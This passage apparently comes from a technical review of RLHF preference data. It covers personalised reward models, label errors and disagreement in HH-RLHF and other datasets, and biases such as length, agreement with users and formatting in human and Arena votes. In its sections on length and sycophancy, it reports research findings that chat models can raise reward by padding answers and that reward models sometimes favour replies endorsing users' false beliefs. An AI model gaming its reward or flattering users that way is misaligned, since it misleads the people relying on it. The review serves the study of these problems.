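| Ryan and colleagues | Selected hard pairs | 64.3% | 63.1% |
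| *P-GenRM* | Selected hard pairs | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| *P-GenRM*, averaging 24 scores | Selected hard pairs | 63.3% | 68.1% |
| Raj | From a wide range of participants | 68.3% | 68.3% |

*LoRe*'s large gain is impressive because the method had only about four examples from each new person. But neither of the other teams that built personalised models compared them with *LoRe*, and they used a harder set of pairs. Ryan and colleagues kept only prompts where personal taste seemed likely to matter, and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed.

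On those pairs, three earlier personalised methods scored 54–58%, compared with 62–64% for the pooled models. Part of the gap may arise because the pooled models were trained on all of PRISM, not just the selected part. The personalised methods also scored lower because they failed to adapt to new people. When Bose's team tested one of them, PAL, it was right 70.8% of the time for people in its training data and 59.0% for new people.

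Personalising alone doesn't explain the two-point gain in *P-GenRM*, because the model also reasons in writing before it gives a score and the pooled model doesn't. A person's own history contributed most to the model's accuracy, which fell to 57.7% when the model used only the guides borrowed from similar people.

### Correcting for how people use the slider

Raj tackles a simpler difference between people, which is that one person's 60 may be another's 80. The method fits a straight line for each participant, to turn the pooled model's score into a predicted rating:

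predicted rating = α × reward score + β

Here β is the person's baseline and α is how sharply their ratings rise with the score. A line fitted to one person's ratings alone can be unreliable, so Raj moves it towards the average line, moving it further when there is less evidence about that person. Suppose the baseline fitted to one person's ratings is 80 and the average baseline is 65. If the person's own data has a weight of 0.6, the estimate is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 65 = 74.

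This reduced the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%. Accuracy on pairs did not change, because as long as α is positive, the reply with the higher score also gets the higher predicted rating. Most of the improvement also appeared when Raj shuffled the reward scores at random, so it came largely from knowing how generously each person rates rather than what they like.

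Demographic profiles were a poor substitute for this kind of personal history. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained how people used the scale. The only clear link was between gender and the baseline, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. For preferences, Ryan's team found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted 57.8% of choices when given examples of a person's past choices, and 53.9% when given their demographic details.

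Groups can differ on average even when the people within each group differ far more from one another. PRISM's profiles are therefore better suited to checking whether a sample leaves some groups worse off than to predicting what one person will like.

### Asking the same people two years later

Accuracy on old pairs doesn't show whether people would notice the difference in a chat. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this by inviting PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

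- an ordinary Llama model
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt
- a Llama model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences
- a Llama model trained with a form of DPO that also learns a short code for each participant, which it reads before the prompt.

People preferred both trained models to the other two, but they liked the personalised one only slightly more than the pooled one. Nearly all of the benefit of PRISM's data therefore came from what its participants had in common. The personalised model may have had too little to learn from, because most people had contributed only about six conversations. Some of their tastes may also have changed since then.

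The team also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the right order overall, but predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own consistency would allow. This is a reason to distrust personalised methods tested only on simulated users, as well as the simulated preferences that others have added to PRISM.

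### Why the gains are small

The replies may be part of the explanation. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for personal data to be useful: people must differ in ways that can change which reply is best for them. If all the candidate replies share the same values and style, even large differences between people may not affect which one they choose. This fits the Meta team's finding that PRISM's replies are too alike.

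Verhoeven and colleagues found another reason by studying what pooled reward models learn from the two datasets. They trained the same small model 25 times, each time leaving out some of the people, and compared its accuracy on pairs it had and hadn't seen. They didn't train personalised models, so their results apply only to pooled ones.

In PRISM, the strongest influence on the reward model was which of the 21 chatbots had written each reply. The reward model learned to recognise the style of chatbots that people generally liked, and did badly when someone preferred a reply from a less popular one. A model trained on everyone's ratings together can therefore get many PRISM pairs right without learning much about what makes a reply good, which raises the score that a personalised model has to beat.

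When a pair covered a politically charged subject and one reply took a side, the rater's preference tended to be only moderately predictable, even after the model had trained on that pair. Knowing the person should help most with these pairs, though the researchers describe this part of their analysis as tentative.

Community Alignment's replies at each turn all come from one model, so this shortcut isn't available. The reward models did much worse on unseen annotators with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators joined in a second recruitment round, which Meta's team added to bring in more people with less education. Their English and choice of topics looked much like everyone else's. The researchers treat the pattern as an artifact of how Meta collected the data, but it may also reflect a real difference in taste. In either case, a reward model trained only on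 the first round would probably have predicted these people's choices poorly, and nobody could have noticed without the education field.

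## How much of the labelling is error and how much is disagreement

Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of pairs that HH-RLHF workers had already labelled, and agreed with the workers on only about 63% of them, when guessing would have given about 50%. People disagree partly because they want different things, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. But they also misclick, misunderstand the task, or pick a reply when they have no preference. These causes need different remedies, but they look the same in a file of chosen and rejected replies.

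A short calculation shows how much the 63% might matter. Suppose every pair has a better reply, every judge finds it with the same probability q, and judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.63 gives a q of about 0.755. About a quarter of the labels would then be wrong, and a reward model that always picked the better reply would match only about 75% of them. Anthropic's final reward model matched 74% of the labels in the base tranche of helpfulness data, which on this view is close to the highest accuracy possible.

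### Where the calculation fails

The researchers and workers were probably not equally reliable. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the workers were right only 66% of the time. The workers could also have been more reliable than the researchers, because they had asked the questions and knew what they wanted.

Their mistakes were not independent either. A polished false answer can fool both judges, and shared mistakes raise agreement without making anyone more accurate, so the true q could be below 0.755. A reward model can also learn to predict shared mistakes, such as the HH-RLHF workers' preference for replies with broken links, and so match more labels than are correct.

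Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose everyone agrees on 26% of pairs and labels the rest at random. Two judges would again agree 63% of the time (26% plus half of 74%), but now no model could match more than 63% of new labels. Anthropic's reward model did better than that on all three tranches of helpfulness data. So either the real labels fall somewhere between the two cases, or the researchers' sample was unusually hard.

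Finally, there may be no reply that is better for everyone. To the extent that the researchers and workers had different tastes, it makes no sense to call a quarter of the labels wrong.

### What repeated labels can tell apart

Researchers can collect repeated labels by asking other people about the same pair or by asking the same person again. The two give different information:

| Cause | Same person, asked again | Other people | What would help confirm it |
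|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Usually changes the answer | Mostly disagree with the label | The person corrects it when shown it |
| An unclear task | Usually repeats the answer | Split | Clearer instructions reduce the split |
| A difference of taste | Usually repeats the answer | Split | The split survives clearer instructions |
| An answer made up on the spot | Often changes the answer | Split | The answer shifts with wording or order |

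Asking other people shows that a pair is disputed, but not why, since a lone dissenter may have misclicked or may have an unusual taste. Asking the same person again separates the second and third causes from an unclear task and a difference of taste, but can't separate those two from each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three could answer consistently while judging different qualities.

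Clearer instructions probably prevent some disagreements between annotators, as they seem to have done for HelpSteer2. HH-RLHF has no repeated labels, so outsiders have had to estimate its errors in other ways.

### Three ways of looking for errors in HH-RLHF

One way to look for labelling errors is to train several reward models on the data and find labels that conflict with their predictions. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used such an ensemble to find noisy HH-RLHF pairs and flip their labels, according to *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026). Using several models protects against the quirks of any one of them, but the method can still miss errors common enough for all the models to learn. It also can't distinguish a minority's sincere preference from a mistake.

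*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest estimate. Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a model's predictions, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples, or 38.97%. The sample count is exactly twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF, which is 160,800. Pan and colleagues train reward models on single replies, so they probably counted each pair as two samples, a good reply and a bad one.

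If so, the 38.97% is not the share of pairs with a wrong label. A chosen reply only has to be better than one alternative, and many chosen replies in the harmlessness data are harmful. A model given such a reply alone will reasonably predict that it is bad, and Cleanlab will flag a label that was correct as a comparison. Depending on how often both replies in a pair are flagged, between 39% and 78% of pairs would contain a flagged reply, which is hard to believe as an error rate.

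The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 47.77% of the samples from SHP. Those samples often pair two decent Reddit comments, and it is hard to tell from one comment alone whether it got more votes than the other. Cleanlab flagged only 3.58% of the samples from the original HelpSteer, whose annotators scored each reply separately. HelpSteer proved poor training data for reward models, so its low figure is weak evidence of careful labelling.

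Song and colleagues, at Google, compared each HH-RLHF pair with similar pairs:

1. For every pair, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts.
2. They measured how likely a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, was to name the reply that the human label favoured.
3. They measured this again after showing the model one of the similar pairs with its label, and repeated this for all 15.
4. They flagged the roughly 5% of pairs where the average change was most unusual for pairs of that kind.
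5. They showed each flagged pair to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beside the similar pair that most reduced confidence in its label, and asked whether either label was objectively wrong.

A pair could be unusual in two ways. In some cases, the model rated the label as plausible until it was given examples of how people had labelled similar pairs. In others, it gave the label a very low probability from the start, and the examples raised that probability somewhat.

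In the training data, the method flagged 8,500 pairs, and Gemini judged 3,873 of the labels wrong, including some on the similar pairs. In the test data, the method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs, and Gemini judged 191 of those labels wrong. In one of those 191 pairs, a person who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The chosen reply suggests trying it to find out, and the rejected one recommends a bus or an Uber. Workers on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF were asked to pick the more harmful reply, so a worker who forgot this and picked the safer one would have produced this label.

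The 191 errors are about 2% of the test set, but they come only from the flagged pairs and their neighbours. Song and colleagues' random control samples are a better guide to the total. Gemini found fault with 18.4% of the random test pairs, and at that rate the whole test set would contain nearly 1,600 such pairs.

| Evidence on HH-RLHF | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers judge a sample again | They disagree with about 37% of labels |
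| Cleanlab checks replies, probably one at a time | It flags 38.97% of replies |
| Gemini judges random training pairs | It faults 14.9% of labels |
| Gemini judges random test pairs | It faults 18.4% of labels |
| Three AI judges examine the flagged test pairs | All three confirm 38 errors |

Gemini's rates are lower than the researchers' 37% partly because Gemini was told to leave a label alone if the choice was a toss-up or both replies were poor, whereas the researchers presumably had to pick a reply. If Gemini's verdicts were right, about 15–18% of HH-RLHF labels would be clear errors, and much of the remaining disagreement would come from close calls and differences of taste.

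### Can an AI judge correct a human label?

Those verdicts are hard to verify. Song and colleagues also had two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, judge the 450 flagged test pairs. Any two of the three judges agreed on 60–68% of pairs, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its workers. At least two judges agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. Gemini also gave a different verdict on 9 of 99 training pairs when the researchers had it judge them a second time.

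The judges' instructions give harmlessness priority over helpfulness. Anthropic had let its workers decide what both words meant, and most of them worked on only one quality at a time. If a worker on the helpfulness task preferred a useful answer to a cautious refusal, that choice may conflict with the judges' rule, which was introduced four years later.

As support, Song and colleagues report that three other models, one of them trained on HH-RLHF, disagreed with 35–39% of all the test labels, but with 73–83% of the 191 labels that Gemini had classified as errors and 87–95% of the 38 unanimous errors. But the method had used a language model to flag pairs with unlikely labels, so other language models were likely to disagree with those labels too. The three models also disagreed with 53–61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, so the relevant comparison is between 53–61% and 73–83%.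 The models and judges may also share preferences that people don't have, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

As a better check, the team trained a Qwen model with DPO on nearly all the HH-RLHF training pairs, using Anthropic's original human labels. By late in training, the model favoured the chosen reply in 71% of ordinary pairs but only 41% of those with confirmed errors. After 100 steps, when the model fitted both groups about equally well, 57% of the confirmed errors already pushed it against the direction training was about to move it, compared with 37% of ordinary pairs. Most of that movement came from other workers' labels, so the disputed labels do conflict with the rest of the dataset.

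This shows that the labels are unusual, but not necessarily wrong. If a fifth of workers had wanted blunter answers than everyone else, a model trained on all the labels would also have failed to learn those workers' labels. Hardly anyone would defend the label in the drunk driver example. But when one reply in a pair refuses a borderline request, only people can judge whether the worker made a mistake, and the audit of the training data included no new human judgments.

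### An error that several annotators share

The same method found errors in HelpSteer2, where at least three people had scored every reply. Song and colleagues started with 8,433 replies that had the top score for helpfulness. They flagged 344 that made a model worse at predicting other top-scoring replies, then looked for replies that were similar, answered similar prompts and had scored below 2. This produced 70 pairs. Gemini classified 18 of them as real contradictions, compared with four of the 70 control pairs, which came from replies the method hadn't flagged.

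In one pair, two users wanted studies about road-reporting systems for a student project. The reply that scored 4 listed five impressive references that Song and colleagues couldn't verify. The reply that scored 1 cited vague studies with suspiciously good results. Other top-scoring replies had wrong calendar dates or ignored a required format.

The 18 contradictions are far too few to estimate HelpSteer2's error rate, but they show that repeated labelling can miss errors that annotators share. If three annotators all accept a reference list without checking it, they will agree, and a filter that removes disagreement will keep the reply. HelpSteer3's filtering has the same weakness. Adding annotators helps against slips, but catching errors like this requires annotators who have time to check the references.

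### What wrong labels cost a reward model

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen, Sharma and Qin measured the effect of additional labelling errors by flipping labels at random in four datasets and training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the results. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, the AI-labelled UltraFeedback, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with labels from people and AI.

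With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79–93% of their best accuracy on HH-RLHF, 85–94% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 92–95% on the other two. Shen and colleagues concluded that all four datasets were extremely robust to noise. This overstates their robustness, because a model that guesses is still right half the time. If a model's best accuracy on HH-RLHF was 70%, keeping 89% of it leaves 62%, which cuts its lead over guessing from 20 points to 12. Keeping 79% leaves about 55%, a lead of only 5 points.

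Still, it is surprising that so many wrong labels don't do more damage. The Bradley–Terry model explains why. Suppose 73% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and 30% of labels then get flipped. The share of labels favouring A becomes:

0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.59

A is still ahead, so a reward model with enough data ranks it first, but the score gap that fits the labels falls from 1 to about 0.37. Shen and colleagues found that their models' predicted probabilities also moved towards 50% as noise increased. The predictions for HH-RLHF and the Arena votes reached 50% with less added noise than those for the other datasets, which may mean that these two had more noise to begin with.

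Random label flips are the least harmful kind of error. If annotators consistently reward invented references, their errors all favour the same fault, and more data only strengthens the reward model's preference for it.

The same experiments showed little benefit from dataset size alone. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best results on RewardBench's safety questions at every size tested, and 10,000 of its pairs did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. More data improved accuracy on unseen pairs from the same dataset, but for most datasets it didn't improve most of RewardBench's categories. The two replies in an HH-RLHF pair tended to be much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair. Choosing pairs with more distinct replies usually helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones.

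Given this tolerance for noise, correcting a few thousand labels should have a small effect, and it did. Song and colleagues trained four versions of a Qwen model, with these results on the original test labels:

| Treatment of the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No changes | 68.45% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, without an AI judge | 68.79% |
| Labels flipped where Gemini called them reversed, hopeless pairs deleted | 68.96% |

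The last version gained half a percentage point, but a second run of the same treatment, with an earlier version of the training software, scored only 68.55%. The team also took a partly trained model and finished its training five times with the repaired data and five times with the original data. The repaired data raised the average score on the corrected test labels by 0.15 points. On the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, the gain was 3.6 points, but that result is partly circular because Gemini chose both the training corrections and the test answers.

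Deleting every flagged pair worked nearly as well as having Gemini judge them. Deletion is probably enough for someone who only wants a slightly better reward model. Wrong labels in the test data matter more, because they can reverse a close comparison between two models no matter how clean the training data is.

### Using several labels for each pair

Researchers can study error and disagreement more directly when a dataset keeps every annotator's label. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them subject experts, and records which annotator gave each label and how confident they were. NVIDIA's release of HelpSteer2's disagreements has 11,824 pairs with their individual labels, but no annotator IDs.

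*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to estimate how reliable each person is. It builds on a statistical method from 1979, which starts with a guess at the right answer to every comparison. The method estimates from those guesses how often each annotator is right, uses the estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

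Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first prefers reply A and the others prefer B. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds are:

A : B = (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 4 : 1

The method gives A, though a majority vote would have given B. The full version also allows for ties and for people who make one kind of mistake more often than another.

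Training gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. With Huang and colleagues' preferred setting, a 3–2 split between equally reliable people counts a little over half as much as a unanimous vote. The method also classifies many more comparisons as ties and drops them. On MultiPref, 29% of comparisons were ties, up from 12% with simple averaging.

The results are mixed. With MultiPref, a Llama model's win rate on ArenaHard was 46.6% using the method and 43.7% using ordinary DPO, but a Qwen model's was 77.1% using the method and 78.2% using ordinary DPO. Dropping the comparisons annotators were least sure about gave the Llama model about half of the gain (45.2%). With HelpSteer2's disagreements, the Llama model scored 36.7% using the method and 35.0% using ordinary DPO, both below the 36.9% it scored before any of this training.

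The HelpSteer2 estimates have a further problem because the data has no annotator IDs. Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first for a reply as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on, which reduced about 1,000 people to six. They argue that this still captures something real because scoring patterns differ between the six positions. But NVIDIA brought in a fourth and fifth person only when the first scores for a reply were far apart. The later positions therefore contain mostly disputed replies, which could produce different patterns even if all the annotators were alike.

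A deeper problem is that the method assumes each comparison has a true answer. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to impose one objectively correct answer, but the method still treats a person who often disagrees with the others as unreliable. Someone with uncommon tastes, or an expert who spots errors that everyone else misses, could therefore lose influence. A good test would be whether the method gives MultiPref's experts higher scores.

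*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) treats disagreement as a sign that the choice was close. Its reward model learns to score two replies further apart when annotators agreed more, or when one person decided faster. Some people are quick at everything, so the method compares response times only within groups, such as one person's answers. In simulations where the researchers knew the true preferences, the method needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy.

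This treats a split vote more gently, but it can misrepresent a split between two camps with strong, opposite views. Response times could help identify such cases, since people in both camps should decide quickly.

### Are some labels not preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should ask whether people's answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

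Other answers are real judgments that people build on the spot from whatever they notice. In a classic example, a treatment sounds better when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues think such judgments are still informative, but that non-attitudes carry no information and should be left out of the training data. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, but they worry about harm, politics and other questions of value.

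They tested the idea on two datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had rated nearly identical material twice, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then examined 44 of these cases, in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as judgments built on the spot. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

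In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. In each of three pairs, the prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the overall verdict more permissive, rather than averaging out like random noise.

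### Testing the argument

The 18.6% figure is questionable because it may add together two separate results. The researchers split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five people and took a majority vote. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The total, 28, is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If that is where the figure comes from, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts, and removing the more consistent half changed about 7%. Some close verdicts would change with any smaller group, and the researchers don't report how many change with a random half.

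Their measure of inconsistency is also doubtful here. It measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to that person's ratings in general. It doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. A person who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can therefore look inconsistent, while someone who gives every prompt on a theme the maximum rating looks consistent. This could explain at least part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings.

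The PRISM results have problems too. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar items they rated. This figure seems to come from a pool of 43,933 pairs, in which 55% of scores conflict, rather than from the 683 cases in which 20% do. Nearly every participant appears in the larger pool, even though most had only about six conversations on subjects of their own choosing. This is most likely because the pool includes different replies to the same prompt, which participants were supposed to score differently.

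Even the 44 identical cases may not all show people changing their minds. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the chosen model gave two replies at once, which could be identical. One of the published examples is a long reply to a user's thanks for investment advice, with scores of 100 and 50. That exchange is unlikely to have happened twice, so the person probably saw both copies side by side. Several other examples also include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, perhaps because the person rated one copy and left the other slider alone. That would be a slip or an interface fault, and weak evidence of whether the person had a preference.

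The reworded prompts in PluriHarms are the strongest evidence. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but a sixth of ratings moved by more than 30 points. One version of the reactor request averaged 15 points higher than the other, which carelessness alone is unlikely to explain. However, this evidence comes from only three pairs of prompts, and one of those isn't a pure rewording, since only one version says that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses found. The often-quoted figure of 36% inconsistent ratings in PluriHarms also includes four pairs that the researchers judged to differ in harm.

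Both datasets contain ratings, whereas most preference data consists of choices between replies. A person in a generous mood may rate two replies 20 points higher than usual and still prefer the same one, so unstable ratings don't prove that choices are equally unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

Most datasets can't be used to separate error from disagreement, because they never show the same item to the same person twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. This would be cheap. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

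## What the labels reward besides quality

Unlike random mistakes, annotators' consistent tendencies don't cancel out in a large dataset. If annotators usually pick the longer reply, or the one that agrees with the user, a reward model will learn to favour length or agreement as well as quality.

### How a rule about length can beat guessing

A feature such as length can predict the labels even if no annotator cares about it. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one reply answers the whole question and the other leaves something out. The complete reply is longer in 800 pairs and shorter in 200. If annotators pick the complete reply 90% of the time, whatever its length, they will pick the longer reply in about 740 pairs.

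A rule that always picks the longer reply matches the label in 720 of the 800 pairs (90%) and 20 of the other 200 (10%), which is 74% of all 1,000 pairs.

A reward model could do better by checking whether a reply is complete, but that requires understanding the question, and length is much easier to detect. A model that used only length would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring the longer reply about one point higher. A chat model trained on those scores could get a higher score by padding an incomplete answer.

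### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured this effect in WebGPT's human comparisons, in Stack Exchange pairs labelled by upvotes, and in RLCD, a synthetic dataset in which a model wrote the better and worse replies under different instructions.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer reply | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
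| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per reply, before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The labels favoured long replies only modestly, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the models scored the two replies in most pairs similarly. When the models scored one reply much higher, it was usually the longer one, whether people had preferred or rejected it.

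The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded replies close to a target length. On WebGPT's questions, the resulting chat model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. AI judges made these comparisons and may favour long replies, but that can't fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight replies from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those replies were longer than the length-trained model's. The researchers suspect that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged empty repetition, so the model added detail instead.

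These experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023, but the problem has persisted. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward for a standard reward model trained on the newer Skywork preference data. The best correction it tested lowered that only to 0.468. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM and Community Alignment relied too heavily on length and compliance with the request when judging unfamiliar pairs.

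Removing pairs until longer and shorter replies are preferred equally often can reduce length bias, but it doesn't always work. LitBench did this for short stories with good results. In Singhal and colleagues' tests, balancing cut the WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, accuracy fell and the correlation with length hardly changed. Balancing worked best on Stack Exchange, where accuracy also fell, but the chat model trained with the balanced data wrote much shorter replies, and AI judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.

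Balancing can also remove a preference that people have. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer reply. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length biases in every reward model it tested, but not always in the same direction. Some models whose makers had curated the data to remove the bias toward long replies scored concise wrong answers above correct ones.

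A gentler method is to add pairs that the reward model can't rank by length. Singhal's team took replies that annotators had rejected and labelled them as better than good replies to a different prompt. To rank these pairs correctly, the reward model has to check whether a reply fits the question. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation between reward and length to 0.35 and raised accuracy slightly to 62.5%.

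### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to find out whether human labels encourage it. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive they were, and whether they matched the user's beliefs. Each feature, φ, was +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if neither did. A regression then estimated a weight, α, for each feature:

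P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen labels from these 23 features alone, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The labels also rewarded truthfulness.

No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. A six-point effect would turn an even choice into 56 to 44, raising the odds by 27%. The true effects could be somewhat larger, because the regression used a prior that most weights were close to zero.

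A reply can match a user's beliefs because those beliefs are true, so this result alone doesn't show that annotators reward flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as a model endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled.

Sharma's team tested that case separately with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers usually preferred a reply that corrected the user and explained the error over one that agreed persuasively, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access, so when they chose wrongly, they probably believed the persuasive reply.

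Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement in three datasets. An AI grader judged whether each claim by a user was valid, then rated the replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

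| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That is a fair summary for HH-RLHF, where the gap nearly disappears for invalid moral claims. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the largest gap they list for Arena is for those same claims. Arena's gap also grows from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, while HH-RLHF's shrinks from 12.5 to 2.9.

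Community Alignment appears to reward agreeable replies least, partly because the two replies were equally agreeable in 70% of its pairs, compared with 40% in HH-RLHF. Excluding those ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The researchers work at Meta, and one helped create Community Alignment. But the datasets' ranking matters less than the evidence that annotators don't reward agreement everywhere.

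### Formatting and Arena's style control

Chat models often use Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. By 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators suspected that some models ranked highly because their replies looked good. Their answer was style control, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds the differences in style between two replies to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

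Here βA and βB are the two models' strengths. The four z terms are the differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold elements, and each γ measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. For length, z starts as:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes the difference relative to the length of the replies. A gap of 20 tokens comes to 0.33 between replies of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between replies of 500 and 520. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale so that their weights are comparable.

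The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together. In effect, it looks at many battles between the same models and checks whether one wins more often when its reply is unusually long compared with its opponent's. The win rates below assume that one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, a typical difference between replies:

| Feature | Weight | Win rate between equal models | Gain in Arena points |
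|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 |

Length matters far more than the other features in LMSYS's regression. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. This means that much of the apparent appeal of lists comes from their appearing in longer replies.

Even effects of this size can reorder a crowded leaderboard. With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), a separate voting project, Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025. In two rounds of its own votes, that project estimated the weight for length at 0.169 and 0.394, with margins of error wide enough to include Arena's figure.

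Tone also affects the labels. LMArena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji counts and an AI classifier's rating of each reply's tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

Style control doesn't isolate a model's real ability. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, and the regression may count that improvement as an effect of length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the same method to the French voting site Compar:IA, warns against reading the adjusted scores as pure skill. Style control also changes only the leaderboard, so anyone who trains a reward model on the votes still has to deal with the style preferences in them.

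### Comparing datasets feature by feature

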